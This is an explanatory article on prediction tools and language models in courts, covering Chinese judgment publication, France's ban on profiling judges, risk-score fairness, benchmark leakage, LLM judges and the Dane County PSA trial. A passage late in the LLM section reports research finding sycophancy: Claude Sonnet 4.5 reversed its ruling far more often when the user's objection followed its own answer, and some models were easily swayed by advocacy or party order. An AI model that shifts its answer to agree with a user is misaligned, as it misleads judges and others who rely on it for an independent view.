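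Chinese courts almost stopped publishing judgments in some kinds of case. In 2022 they decided more than 670,000 administrative cases, which include lawsuits by citizens against government agencies, and published 854 of these judgments, or roughly one in 800, according to the law professor He Haibo in Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments*. The Supreme People's Court has defended publishing less, arguing in a passage quoted by Pekingnology that the law lets the public see judgments but does not require courts to put them all on one website. Uploads have partly recovered since 2024, though Wu and Yang do not yet know whether the recovery extends to all regions and types of case.

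Individual courts rarely publish their total caseloads, so Wu and Yang estimate them from case numbers, which each division of a court assigns in order. Statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. If a division published *k* judgments from one year, and the highest case number among them is *m*, then

estimated total = *m* × (1 + 1/*k*) − 1

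Suppose a division published nine judgments and the highest case number among them is 90. The estimated total is 90 × (1 + 1/9) − 1 = 99 cases, so about 9% are public. The formula assumes the published cases are a random sample of all the division's cases. If the division had withheld everything it received after October, the estimated total would be too low and the court would seem more open than it was.

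Wu and Yang estimate that between 2013 and 2018 courts published 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases. In a check against 110 known totals, the median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones. Courts in western regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang often published much less than those on the coast.

This method would fail if courts hid the case numbers, as some had begun to do. In January 2026, Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* reported that many online judgments no longer showed case numbers or judges' names, and that the Supreme People's Court had told local courts to correct this.

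Wu and Yang attribute part of the civil shortfall to privacy in family and mediated disputes. Settlements leave a more basic gap in every country, because they usually end a case without a ruling on who was right. If people tend to settle when both sides can foresee the result, the cases that reach judgment will be unusually hard to predict. A judge who asks for a prediction in a routine debt claim may then get one based on unusual claims.

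Testing a model on newer judgments does not solve this problem. Liao and colleagues tested VERDICT, their system of courtroom agents, on CJO2025, a set of judgments later than the system's training data. Such a test can show whether a model handles changes over time. But if the newer judgments also come from what courts chose to publish, as the set's name suggests, the test set leaves out the same kinds of case as the training data.

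Courts may have better data. In late 2023, the Supreme People's Court announced a national database of judgments that only court staff can use. It also announced a public database of edited model cases, which held 5,216 cases in December 2025, according to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor. A tool trained on the internal database could avoid many of the gaps, but outside researchers could not check whether it did.

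### The file on the judge's desk

A judge who pastes a witness statement into a chatbot discloses material that no court has anonymised or published. Replacing the names first gives the witness some protection, but it does not protect a secret manufacturing process described in a patent dispute or notes that reveal how the judge intends to rule.

CEPEJ therefore wants courts to use systems under public control. The right-hand column shows what it recommends, which many courts do not yet have:

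| | Public chatbot | Court-controlled system |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The provider's data centres, mainly in the US | Public servers, or a supplier's under a formal contract |
| Reuse | Inputs may help train later models | No retraining without express authorisation |
| Deletion | On the provider's terms | Mandatory after a set period |
| Logs | In the provider's hands | Available to the court for tracing and audit |
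| Access | Inputs may reach third parties | No unauthorised transfers; regular security tests |

CEPEJ's warning about retraining covers paid services as well as free ones, which is too sweeping. Its own guidelines mention countries whose agreements with suppliers guarantee that court data will not be used for retraining. The terms of the contract matter more than whether the service is paid or free.

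Public control creates risks of its own. CEPEJ would entrust the data and servers to the public authority that provides the judiciary's IT, which in some countries is a government ministry. But the state is a party to every criminal prosecution and tax appeal. A log of a judge's prompts might be useful on appeal, but it could also show the judge's provisional views to officials on one side of the case. Courts need rules on who may open the logs as well as where to store them.

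Quebec's guidelines exclude judges' notes, unverified party documents and anything that might be confidential. Canadian Lawyer reports that, according to the guidelines, the last category covers almost all the material behind judges' decisions. In practice, a judge can enter little more than statutes and published judgments.

### May anyone compare judges by name?

Most masking rules protect the people in a case, but France also restricts what others may do with the names of its judges. Under a law of March 2019, courts mask the names of parties and third parties before putting a decision online. A judge's name stays unless disclosing it would threaten the safety or privacy of the judge or people close to them, but nobody may reuse the names of judges or court staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine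 of €300,000.

Before the ban, a tool called SupraLegem analysed French rulings judge by judge. Its developer, writing as pommedeterresautee, recounts the debate in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*. The government's advisers feared that people would use such profiles to campaign against individual judges or to steer their cases towards favourable courts. They also thought the justice system would suffer if people came to believe that results depend on the judge. The Ludet group has since described insults and threats on social media against named judges. Crude statistics can also be unfair, because a judge who rejects 90% of appeals may receive the weakest ones.

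The main argument against the ban is that a case's outcome may depend on which judge hears it, in which case the public has a reason to know. Zambrano (2025) tested this in *The Judge Variable*, using 18,937 French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. He trained some models on the past rulings of a single judge and one on rulings by many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, which had at least 20 times as much training data. The single-judge models did not predict other judges' rulings well.

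This is good evidence that rulings follow local patterns, but weaker evidence that individual judges cause them. Judges in different courts hear cases from different families, and French appeal courts normally decide in panels, so a model trained on one judge's cases may have partly learned the habits of colleagues or the local mix of disputes. Comparing judges in the same court who receive their cases at random would give stronger evidence.

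Some judges want their names removed altogether. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the main judges' union, asked for removal without exception, and the Ludet group agreed almost unanimously. Another union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, had opposed removal in the earlier debate, arguing that judges should not hide. A 2026 criminal justice bill included the change as Article 10, partly to prevent profiling with generative AI, but in June the National Assembly adopted an amendment deleting it. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° 26*, argued that well-funded companies could still reconstruct the missing names, while citizens and independent researchers could not.

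The existing ban makes it harder to find out whether judges defer to software. Comparing a judge's rulings in cases where the score and the record disagree means analysing that judge's professional practice. Zambrano replaced judges' names with codes to comply with French law, and an auditor could do the same. But someone must first use the names to group the rulings, and the ban covers any reuse that has the effect of comparing judges, even if that is not its purpose. If only the courts can safely do such an audit, the public will have to rely on them to publish the results.

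## How good are the predictions, and what can they not tell a judge?

Pretrial risk scores predict moderately better than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six of them, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. This means a tool ranks someone who was rearrested above someone who wasn't about two times in three. AUC values for sentencing tools varied more, from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of over 500 people and from 0.42 (worse than chance) to 0.82 across studies of all sizes.

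The evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than the older formulas. This may be because the inputs are a few simple facts, such as age and past convictions, which leave few complicated patterns to find. Validation studies also rarely report calibration (how closely predicted percentages match actual rates), so judges often can't know whether to trust a percentage.

### Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime

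A tool trained on arrests predicts arrests, which are an imperfect measure of offending because police never catch some offenders and arrest some people who did nothing wrong. Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 300 in each commit an offence. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 150 of its 300 offenders, but only 75 in the second. A score calibrated on these arrests will put the risk at 15% in the first district and 7.5% in the second, although people in both offend at the same rate. A validation study that checked the score against later arrests would find it accurate.

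Leaving race and sex out of the formula does not make it neutral. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones, so a formula that adds risk points for youth adds them more often for Black defendants. Ignoring sex can harm women, because the tool will overstate their risk if they reoffend less often than men with the same record.

There is also more than one way to measure whether a score treats groups equally. One test is whether a flag is right equally often in each group. Another is whether people who would cause no harm have the same chance of a wrong flag, whichever group they belong to. Here is an invented tool that passes the first test and fails the second:

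| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested if released | 400 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | 160 of 600 (27%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The tool also catches the same share of future arrestees in both groups, 60%. The difference in wrong flags follows from arithmetic:

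share of harmless people wrongly flagged = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

Here *b* is the group's rearrest rate (its base rate), *v* is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and *s* is the share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged. If *v* and *s* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have a larger share of its non-rearrested members wrongly flagged. That share can be the same in both groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

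In 2016, ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk by COMPAS. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both could be right, because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending. A court could equalise how often each group is wrongly rated high-risk by setting a higher threshold for one of them, but it would then openly treat people with the same score differently. Better statistics can't determine which inequality is worse. The recorded rates also come from arrests, so part of the difference between groups may reflect where police patrol.

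### Judging a score by the people who were released

Courts see outcomes only for the people they release. This problem, called selective labels, can badly distort a tool's predictions. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants who have each missed court twice. She releases the 40 who bring an employer or relative to vouch for them, and 36 of these come back for their hearings. The court's database lists the missed hearings but not the people who vouched. A model trained on it would estimate a 10% risk for all 100 defendants and recommend releasing the other 60, even though it has no data on whether people like them come back when nobody vouches for them.

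In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a partial solution for New York City, where judges differ in leniency but see broadly similar defendants. They trained a model to predict who would miss court, using many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the trees before it. They could then compare the model with strict judges by using the outcomes of people whom lenient judges had released.

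In a simplified version with invented numbers, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 people, and 15 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 11 miss court. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and "jails" the 10 riskiest. If 7 of those 10 missed court, then 8 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 11 of the strict judge's 80. This comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved, because the lenient judge released everyone the model ranked.

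To simulate a policy for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed people would have behaved if released, based on released people with similar records. They calculated that following the model's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* that the simulated policy also reduced racial disparities.

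These are large gains, but they come from a simulation in which the model's ranking decides every case. With an advisory tool, a judge sees the score and then decides. The judge might override the score when it is right, or follow it only when the two already agree. A tool can therefore outperform judges without improving their decisions, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat a tool's accuracy, its performance against judges and its effect on judges as separate questions. They also find mixed results in comparisons between tools and judges, including the comparison that the Dane County trial of the PSA made possible.

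A judge's decision may also look like a mistake because the judge has other aims or knows something that is missing from the data. For example, a judge worried about violence may jail someone who is likely to return to court. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) tested whether any consistent set of aims and private information could explain each judge's decisions. For at least 20% of the New York City judges studied, none could, so these judges were making systematic errors about risk. The figure is a minimum because the test counts judges as mistaken only when no such explanation fits their decisions. It is a share of judges and does not measure how many bail rulings were wrong.

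Some of what judges know is missing from the data, as Manchanda and colleagues found in Harris County, Texas. They studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. For each magistrate, they generated all the small decision trees that fitted the decisions about as well as the best one. Depending on the magistrate, every tree got the decision wrong in between 2% and 33% of cases.

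Manchanda and colleagues then read the hearing records for a sample of these cases. Each case involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that came up at the hearing but was missing from the database. At least in that sample, the exceptions had explanations other than whim. A risk score computed from the same database would have contained the same errors.

Manchanda and colleagues' main conclusion, that magistrates mostly behave like simple formulas, is less secure. The trees matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions, but only after the researchers set aside the cases that no tree could explain. Magistrates also refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a formula that always predicted refusal would also have matched most decisions.

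### Predicting rulings from facts written afterwards

Most legal judgment prediction systems have a more basic flaw than selective labels. They read a description of the facts taken from the finished judgment, which did not exist when the judge had to decide. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) points out that judges usually settle the facts only when they reach their decision.

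In one of the Chinese cases, a landlord sued a restaurant tenant for 142,082 yuan. The tenant submitted a closure notice and a chat record to show that the restaurant had closed on 31 May. The judge found that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July and owed rent for June, and awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan. Anyone forecasting the outcome beforehand would have had to work out whose evidence the judge would believe, which isn't necessary for a model given the judge's findings.

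Medvedeva and colleagues say a system is "forecasting" if it uses only texts written before the outcome was known, and "classifying" if it uses texts compiled afterwards. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Medvedeva's group found that most published systems classify and that forecasting is harder.

Santosh and colleagues showed how a text can give away the result. Staff at the Strasbourg court draft the facts section while a case is under way and finalise it only after the court has decided. In one widely used collection, about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were complaints the court had rejected as inadmissible, often for formal reasons such as a missed deadline. Nearly all of these began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In the other cases, that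 information was in a different section, which the collection left out.

The word "represented" was therefore a strong clue to the outcome. The length of the text and its paragraph numbers, which started lower in inadmissible cases, were also strong clues. The models used the defendant country's identity too. None of these clues bears on whether a state violated someone's rights. Santosh and colleagues asked an expert on the court to list such clues, then trained models to ignore them. After this training, the passages that influenced the models overlapped more with those legal experts considered relevant.

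Liu and colleagues measured what the judge's findings are worth to a model. They collected 657 Chinese civil cases and asked models whether the court would support each claim fully, partly or not at all:

| Model | From the evidence | From the evidence plus facts the model predicted | From the court's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |

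Always answering "fully" would have been right for 38.7% of the claims, so the models had some skill but not much. GPT-4o had trouble both establishing the facts and applying the law. When both sides had submitted evidence, it got only 52% of claims right even when given the court's findings. The real task may be harder, because Liu and colleagues also took their descriptions of the evidence from finished judgments. The models date from 2024, and later ones would probably do better.

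Models have also been much better at recognising claims that succeed than those that fail. Using the evidence and its own predicted facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted the outcomes of 85% of the claims in cases that the plaintiff won outright, but only 43% in cases that the plaintiff lost. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel, 2022) found a wider gap for the human rights court. A standard model had an F1 score of 75 out of 100 at identifying the rights that the court found a state had violated, but only 10 at identifying the claims that the court rejected, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

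Valvoda and colleagues blame the way researchers usually set up the task. The training labels do not distinguish a right that the court found had not been violated from one that nobody had raised. A model can then score well by identifying what a case is about, without learning why some claims fail. Their best new model raised the score for rejected claims to 24. Such a tool would give a judge little help with a weak claim on a familiar subject.

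By 2026, systems were more accurate on some tasks. When Liao and colleagues tested VERDICT on judgments from after 1 January 2025, it identified the right statute in 90.6% of cases and the right charge in 85.8%, but the right band of prison terms in only 45.7%. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, predicted the right band in 35.4% of cases when used alone. The tools were therefore least accurate on the length of the sentence, which depends most on the judge's discretion.

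In the same test, NeurJudge, a model from 2021, identified the right statute in 78.7% of cases from an older benchmark but 73.7% of the newer ones. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to patterns in the older judgments that no longer held, but VERDICT did better on the newer cases, so the two sets probably differ in difficulty as well as date. VERDICT still reads a narrative of the facts rather than a raw file of conflicting evidence, so its task is closer to classifying than to forecasting.

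### Language models in the judge's seat

Anyone can give a general-purpose language model the facts of a case and ask who should win, without first training it on past rulings. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy. Law students had responded the same way, but the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

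In a follow-up, GPT-5 and human judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or law wrong, while GPT-5 applied the rules consistently and without error, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner thinks this strength may also be a weakness, because students typically apply rules rigidly, and he asked whether people would want law students to be judges.

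Whether sympathy should influence a ruling depends on the case. Few people would want it to determine which state's law governs an accident, and a judge who misreads a rule is not showing mercy. The experiments show that GPT-5 can outperform judges on a question that has a legal answer, but they provide less evidence about questions on which competent judges disagree.

Language models are inconsistent on those harder questions. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) explains that when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave models the same facts and the same law several times, the models often reached different conclusions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested what happens when lawyers of unequal skill argue before a model. It used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one appeal judge had dissented.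 Four models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then decided the cases in 24,000 trials.

A judge should be open to persuasion, but the result should not depend on who could afford the better lawyer. Since each advocate argued both sides equally often, an advocate who won much more than half the time must have owed it to the arguments, not to having the better cases. Suttle and Lillis measure this as

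persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Zero means that the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won.

All 20 set-ups were persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The results for six of the set-ups show that low persuadability is not always a good sign:

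| Judge model | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Ruling changes if the order of the parties is reversed | Ruling changes after hearing only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (reasoning) | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

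Reversing the order of the parties changed GPT-5-nano's ruling more than half the time, so it probably could not tell good arguments from bad ones, even though it seems the hardest to persuade in the first column. The large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were steadier, but the order still changed at least one in nine of their rulings. Courts that want to run a model on their own servers for privacy would need a downloadable one, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, and both were easier to sway.

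Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its answer in 55% of trials when the prompt showed its original ruling followed by the user's argument against it, compared with 11% when the prompt contained only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A judge who objects to the assistant's answer may therefore get agreement instead of a second opinion.

These figures need some caution, partly because better arguments often deserve to win. Suttle and Lillis found that the legal content of the arguments had a small effect. Nobody has run the same test on human judges, so it is unclear whether the models are easier to persuade than people. Stronger models have come out since and may be steadier.

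Advice can vary greatly depending on which AI model gives it. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which five AI systems advised someone who could profit by breaking a contract and compensating the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The advice was for a party rather than a judge, but a court that buys one assistant for all its judges may unknowingly be choosing a particular approach to contracts.

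Predicted sums of money may be especially unstable. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models from 2025 to set compensation in an invented discrimination case. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The study had only ten valid answers per version, but a judge who asked once would not have seen this range.

### What a better model still could not tell a judge

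Greater accuracy would solve only some of these problems, because a forecast of the usual ruling does not show that the ruling is right. Tests against past rulings also reward a model for repeating courts' mistakes. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark for criminal cases, instead scores models against three reference answers written by lawyers. Such a test could in principle give a model credit for disagreeing with a court, although lawyers can be wrong too.

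Similar cases may not have a usual ruling. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases about people aged 24 or younger. A model trained on both magistrates' rulings would predict something in between, which might be neither magistrate's view. The disagreement is a strong argument for giving judges some common guidance, but averaging their rulings does not show which of them is right.

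A rate for a group also doesn't settle an individual case. Suppose the 22-year-old in Dane County missed court last year because he was in hospital. The PSA adds the same points as if he had fled. More detailed data could place him in a smaller group, perhaps of people who missed court once for medical reasons, but the result would still be a rate for that group. The judge has to decide whether the hospital stay makes him different, and Rambachan's results show that judges can get this wrong.

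The law also changes, sometimes suddenly. When a new statute takes effect, there are no judgments under it yet, and a model trained on older judgments will keep predicting outcomes under the old law. VERDICT is meant to adapt by turning new cases into short rules that it can revise. But it learns these rules from decided cases, so judges have to decide the first cases under a new statute without them.

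If judges see a tool's advice before they decide, their judgments partly reflect its predictions, and so does any training data drawn from those judgments. Suppose that courts reject 60% of a certain type of claim, and that a tool predicts rejection for all of them because that is the more likely result. If judges defer to the tool in half of the cases they would otherwise have allowed, rejections rise to 80%. The developer then retrains the tool on the new judgments, which makes it more confident, and if judges respond in the same way again, rejections reach 90%. The tool's measured accuracy has risen from 60% to 90%, although neither the law nor the claims have changed.

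VERDICT's design could strengthen this effect. It stores a case as a precedent only if its own prediction matched the court's ruling, and it gives more weight to rules that keep passing its checks. That works if judges decide independently, but if they have followed VERDICT's advice, it would store that advice as though the court had independently confirmed it.

Risk scores can distort the data used to check their accuracy. If judges jail everyone with a high score, nobody learns how many of those people would have come back to court. If judges instead release them under close supervision, officers may detect offences that they would have missed in other people, and the score will seem to have been right.

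Courts can limit the problem by recording which decisions followed advice and by withholding the tool in a random share of cases. Developers could then retrain and test the tool on decisions it did not influence.

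## What did the randomised trial of a risk score in court find?

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County withheld the PSA risk score in about half of its bail hearings, chosen more or less at random. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues knew of no earlier randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score with judges deciding real cases. The score moved decisions slightly towards its recommendations, but researchers found no clear effect on errors, rearrests or time in jail.

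### Even and odd case numbers

A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the number was even, staff printed the PSA report and gave copies to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender. If it was odd, the software blocked printing. Greiner and colleagues recommended this method partly because a clerk usually read out the number at the start of the hearing, so anyone in the room could notice a missing printout. No official they asked could think of a way to manipulate the numbers. Assignment by case number worked much like a coin toss, though it isn't strictly random, and the two groups of defendants had similar backgrounds.

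The statistical papers refer to "the judge", but court commissioners made these decisions, usually Jason Hanson. WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) describes a May 2018 hearing before another commissioner, Brian Asmus. The defendant, a 27-year-old man, had spent 11 days in jail. He had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. He scored 3 out of 6 on the PSA for risk of a new arrest and 4 out of 6 for risk of missing court, and the printout recommended release on a signature bond without conditions. Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation.

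A trial can only show how judges' decisions differ on average, across many cases, with and without a printout. Nobody can know whether Asmus would have released this man without the printout.

The main analyses compare signature bonds with cash bail in 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first hearing in the study. Some people given cash bail pay it and are released, and a few people given signature bonds stay in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

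### Comparing errors that nobody can count

Researchers can count the false negatives in this trial, because records show which of the people released on a signature were arrested again. They can't count the false positives (here, needless cash bail orders), because no record can show whether a person given cash bail would have been arrested again if released on a signature instead. This is known as the selective labels problem.

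They can still work out whether the score increases or reduces false positives. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 cases:

| | With the score | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 700 | 680 | +20 |
| Released and rearrested (false negatives) | 175 | 180 | −5 |
| Released and not rearrested (correct releases) | 525 | 500 | +25 |
| Needless cash bail (false positives) | Unknown | Unknown | −25 |
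| All errors | Unknown | Unknown | −30 |

Random assignment means that, apart from chance, both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Each of these people is either a correct release or a false positive, so if the score adds 25 correct releases, it must remove 25 false positives.

If 750 people in each group would stay out of trouble, there are 225 false positives with the score (750 − 525) and 250 without it (750 − 500). Adding the false negatives gives 400 errors with the score and 430 without. If the true number were 800, there would be 450 and 480 errors. Each group's error rate depends on a number nobody knows, but the difference between the groups is 30 errors in both cases.

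The two kinds of error need not count equally. If a false positive is *c* times as costly as a false negative, then

change in total cost = change in false negatives − *c* × change in correct releases

With *c* = 1, this gives −5 − 25 = −30, the change in the number of errors. With *c* = 2, it gives −5 − 50 = −55, so the score looks better to someone who especially dislikes needless cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues set out this method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published in PNAS in September 2025. It assumes that the printout can affect a defendant's later behaviour only by changing the bail decision. They say the trial's design guarantees this, but the county's default for supervision casts some doubt on it. Without a printout, the pretrial office chose the level of supervision itself, so two similar people released on a signature could be supervised differently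 because one had an even case number and the other an odd one. If supervision affects rearrests, the two groups may not contain the same number of people who would avoid rearrest, and the comparison of false positives could be wrong in either direction.

### A small move towards the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA raised the commissioners' agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. The standard error was 2.0 points, so the true increase was probably between about 2 and 10 points. The commissioners still departed from the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases, and when they did, the recommendation was usually harsher than their decision.

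Releases did not fall as agreement rose. Imai and colleagues counted 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 948 cases with the score and 943 without. The score seems to have led to stricter decisions for some people and more lenient ones for roughly as many others.

Greater agreement also need not mean better decisions. If the recommendation and the commissioner are wrong about equally often when they differ, following the recommendation more often replaces some mistakes with others. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors, and they did not find that seeing the printout helped commissioners judge which recommendations to override.

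The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper, from a slightly earlier version of the same data, give a sense of the size of the effect:

| | With the score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 948 | 943 |
| Released on a signature | 705 | 705 |
| Released and rearrested | 202 | 211 |
| Released and not rearrested | 503 | 494 |
| Released and missed court | 221 | 218 |
| Released and did not miss court | 484 | 487 |

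Applying the method from the invented example to the rearrest figures gives 11 fewer false negatives and 7 fewer false positives per 1,000 cases, or about 17 fewer errors in total (the separate figures are rounded). But by a simple calculation, the margin for chance is about 73 errors per 1,000 in either direction, so the data are compatible with anything from about 90 fewer errors to 55 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues' statistical adjustments may narrow this range somewhat. But a real improvement of 30 errors per 1,000, as in the invented example, could easily have gone undetected, so the first-year results are only weak evidence that the score has no effect.

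The result also depends on what counts as a mistake. In their main results, Ben-Michael and colleagues use rearrest to define a correct decision. But Wisconsin law allowed commissioners to set bail only as high as necessary to make the person return to court, and commissioners mainly considered the risk of a missed hearing when choosing between cash bail and a signature. With missed hearings in place of rearrest, the same calculation gives about 8 more errors per 1,000 with the score, which is also well within the margin for chance.

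Both definitions count cash bail as "correct" for anyone who would have got into trouble on a signature bond, even if the bail prevents nothing. In the first-year data, police rearrested 110 of the 481 people with cash bail. The commissioner's decision still counts as correct for any of those 110 who would also have been rearrested on a signature bond.

Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the score made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores. Commissioners imposed cash bail on 33 of 204 women when they had the score and 41 of 196 when they did not. For men, the figures were 210 of 744 and 197 of 747. A difference of a few women could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences.

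### Would the formula do better alone?

No group in the trial had its bail set by the formula alone. But the researchers knew what the formula would have recommended in every case, so they could calculate the best and worst results it might have produced.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a commissioner departs from the formula's recommendation in 300 of 1,000 cases. In 200 of them, the commissioner releases someone for whom the formula recommends cash bail. Police rearrest 60 of these people, but not the other 140. Following the formula in these 200 cases would have avoided 60 false negatives and caused 140 false positives.

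In the other 100 cases, the commissioner imposes cash bail on someone whom the formula would release. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved:

| If all 100 would have | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out of trouble | 40 more | 60 fewer | 20 fewer |
| Been rearrested | 140 more | 40 more | 180 more |

The formula certainly causes more false positives than the commissioner, but it might make slightly fewer errors in total. Suppose a false positive is 1.5 times as bad as a false negative. Even in the formula's best case, its 40 extra false positives then do as much harm as the 60 false negatives it avoids. If a false positive is more than 1.5 times as bad, the commissioner does better whatever the 100 people would have done.

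In the real data, the equivalent ratio was 1.78, after allowing for chance. Someone who thinks a needless cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a rearrest should prefer the commissioners to the formula. Below that ratio, the evidence was inconclusive. The evidence did not favour the formula at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that replacing the judge with the PSA makes decisions less accurate. The evidence supports this well for false positives, which were clearly more common under the PSA. It is inconclusive for total errors, which weight false positives and false negatives equally (a ratio of 1). In cases with non-white defendants, however, the PSA made significantly more total errors than the unaided commissioners.

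The formula's harshness comes partly from the county's cut-off for recommending cash bail, so the trial tested the county's policy along with the scores.

The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, to choose between cash bail and release using the same facts that the PSA uses. It too was harsher than the commissioners and produced more false positives, overall and among white, non-white, male and female defendants. False negatives did not differ significantly in most comparisons. But Llama 3 is an old model and was not given the police affidavit or the lawyers' arguments, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

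A court could also show judges the score only when it seems to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best simple rule for doing this, requiring it to change in only one direction as the scores rose. The rule they found shows the recommendation only for people who have a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and a new arrest. It would lead to 10 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than never showing the recommendation. The gain is small, and a rule fitted to one county's data may do worse elsewhere. The rule also relies on the violence flag, which Hanson paid little attention to.

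### What the full trial showed

In December 2019, Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that the PSA was "the best tool I have" and that it improved his decisions. He said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on missed hearings, new arrests or time in jail.

The final results, which the researchers presented to the county in January 2024, showed no significant effect on any of these. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises 30 months of cases, each followed for up to two years. Police made at least one new arrest in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

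Decisions did move modestly towards the recommendations. These are the results for people with a new-arrest score of 5, the same as the invented 22-year-old's:

| | With the score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

For people like him, the printout lowered the chance of release on a signature by 13 percentage points. Most of the extra cash bail was for small amounts, which may help explain why the total time in jail hardly changed. Across all cases, more lenient decisions for people with low scores may also have offset stricter ones for people with high scores.

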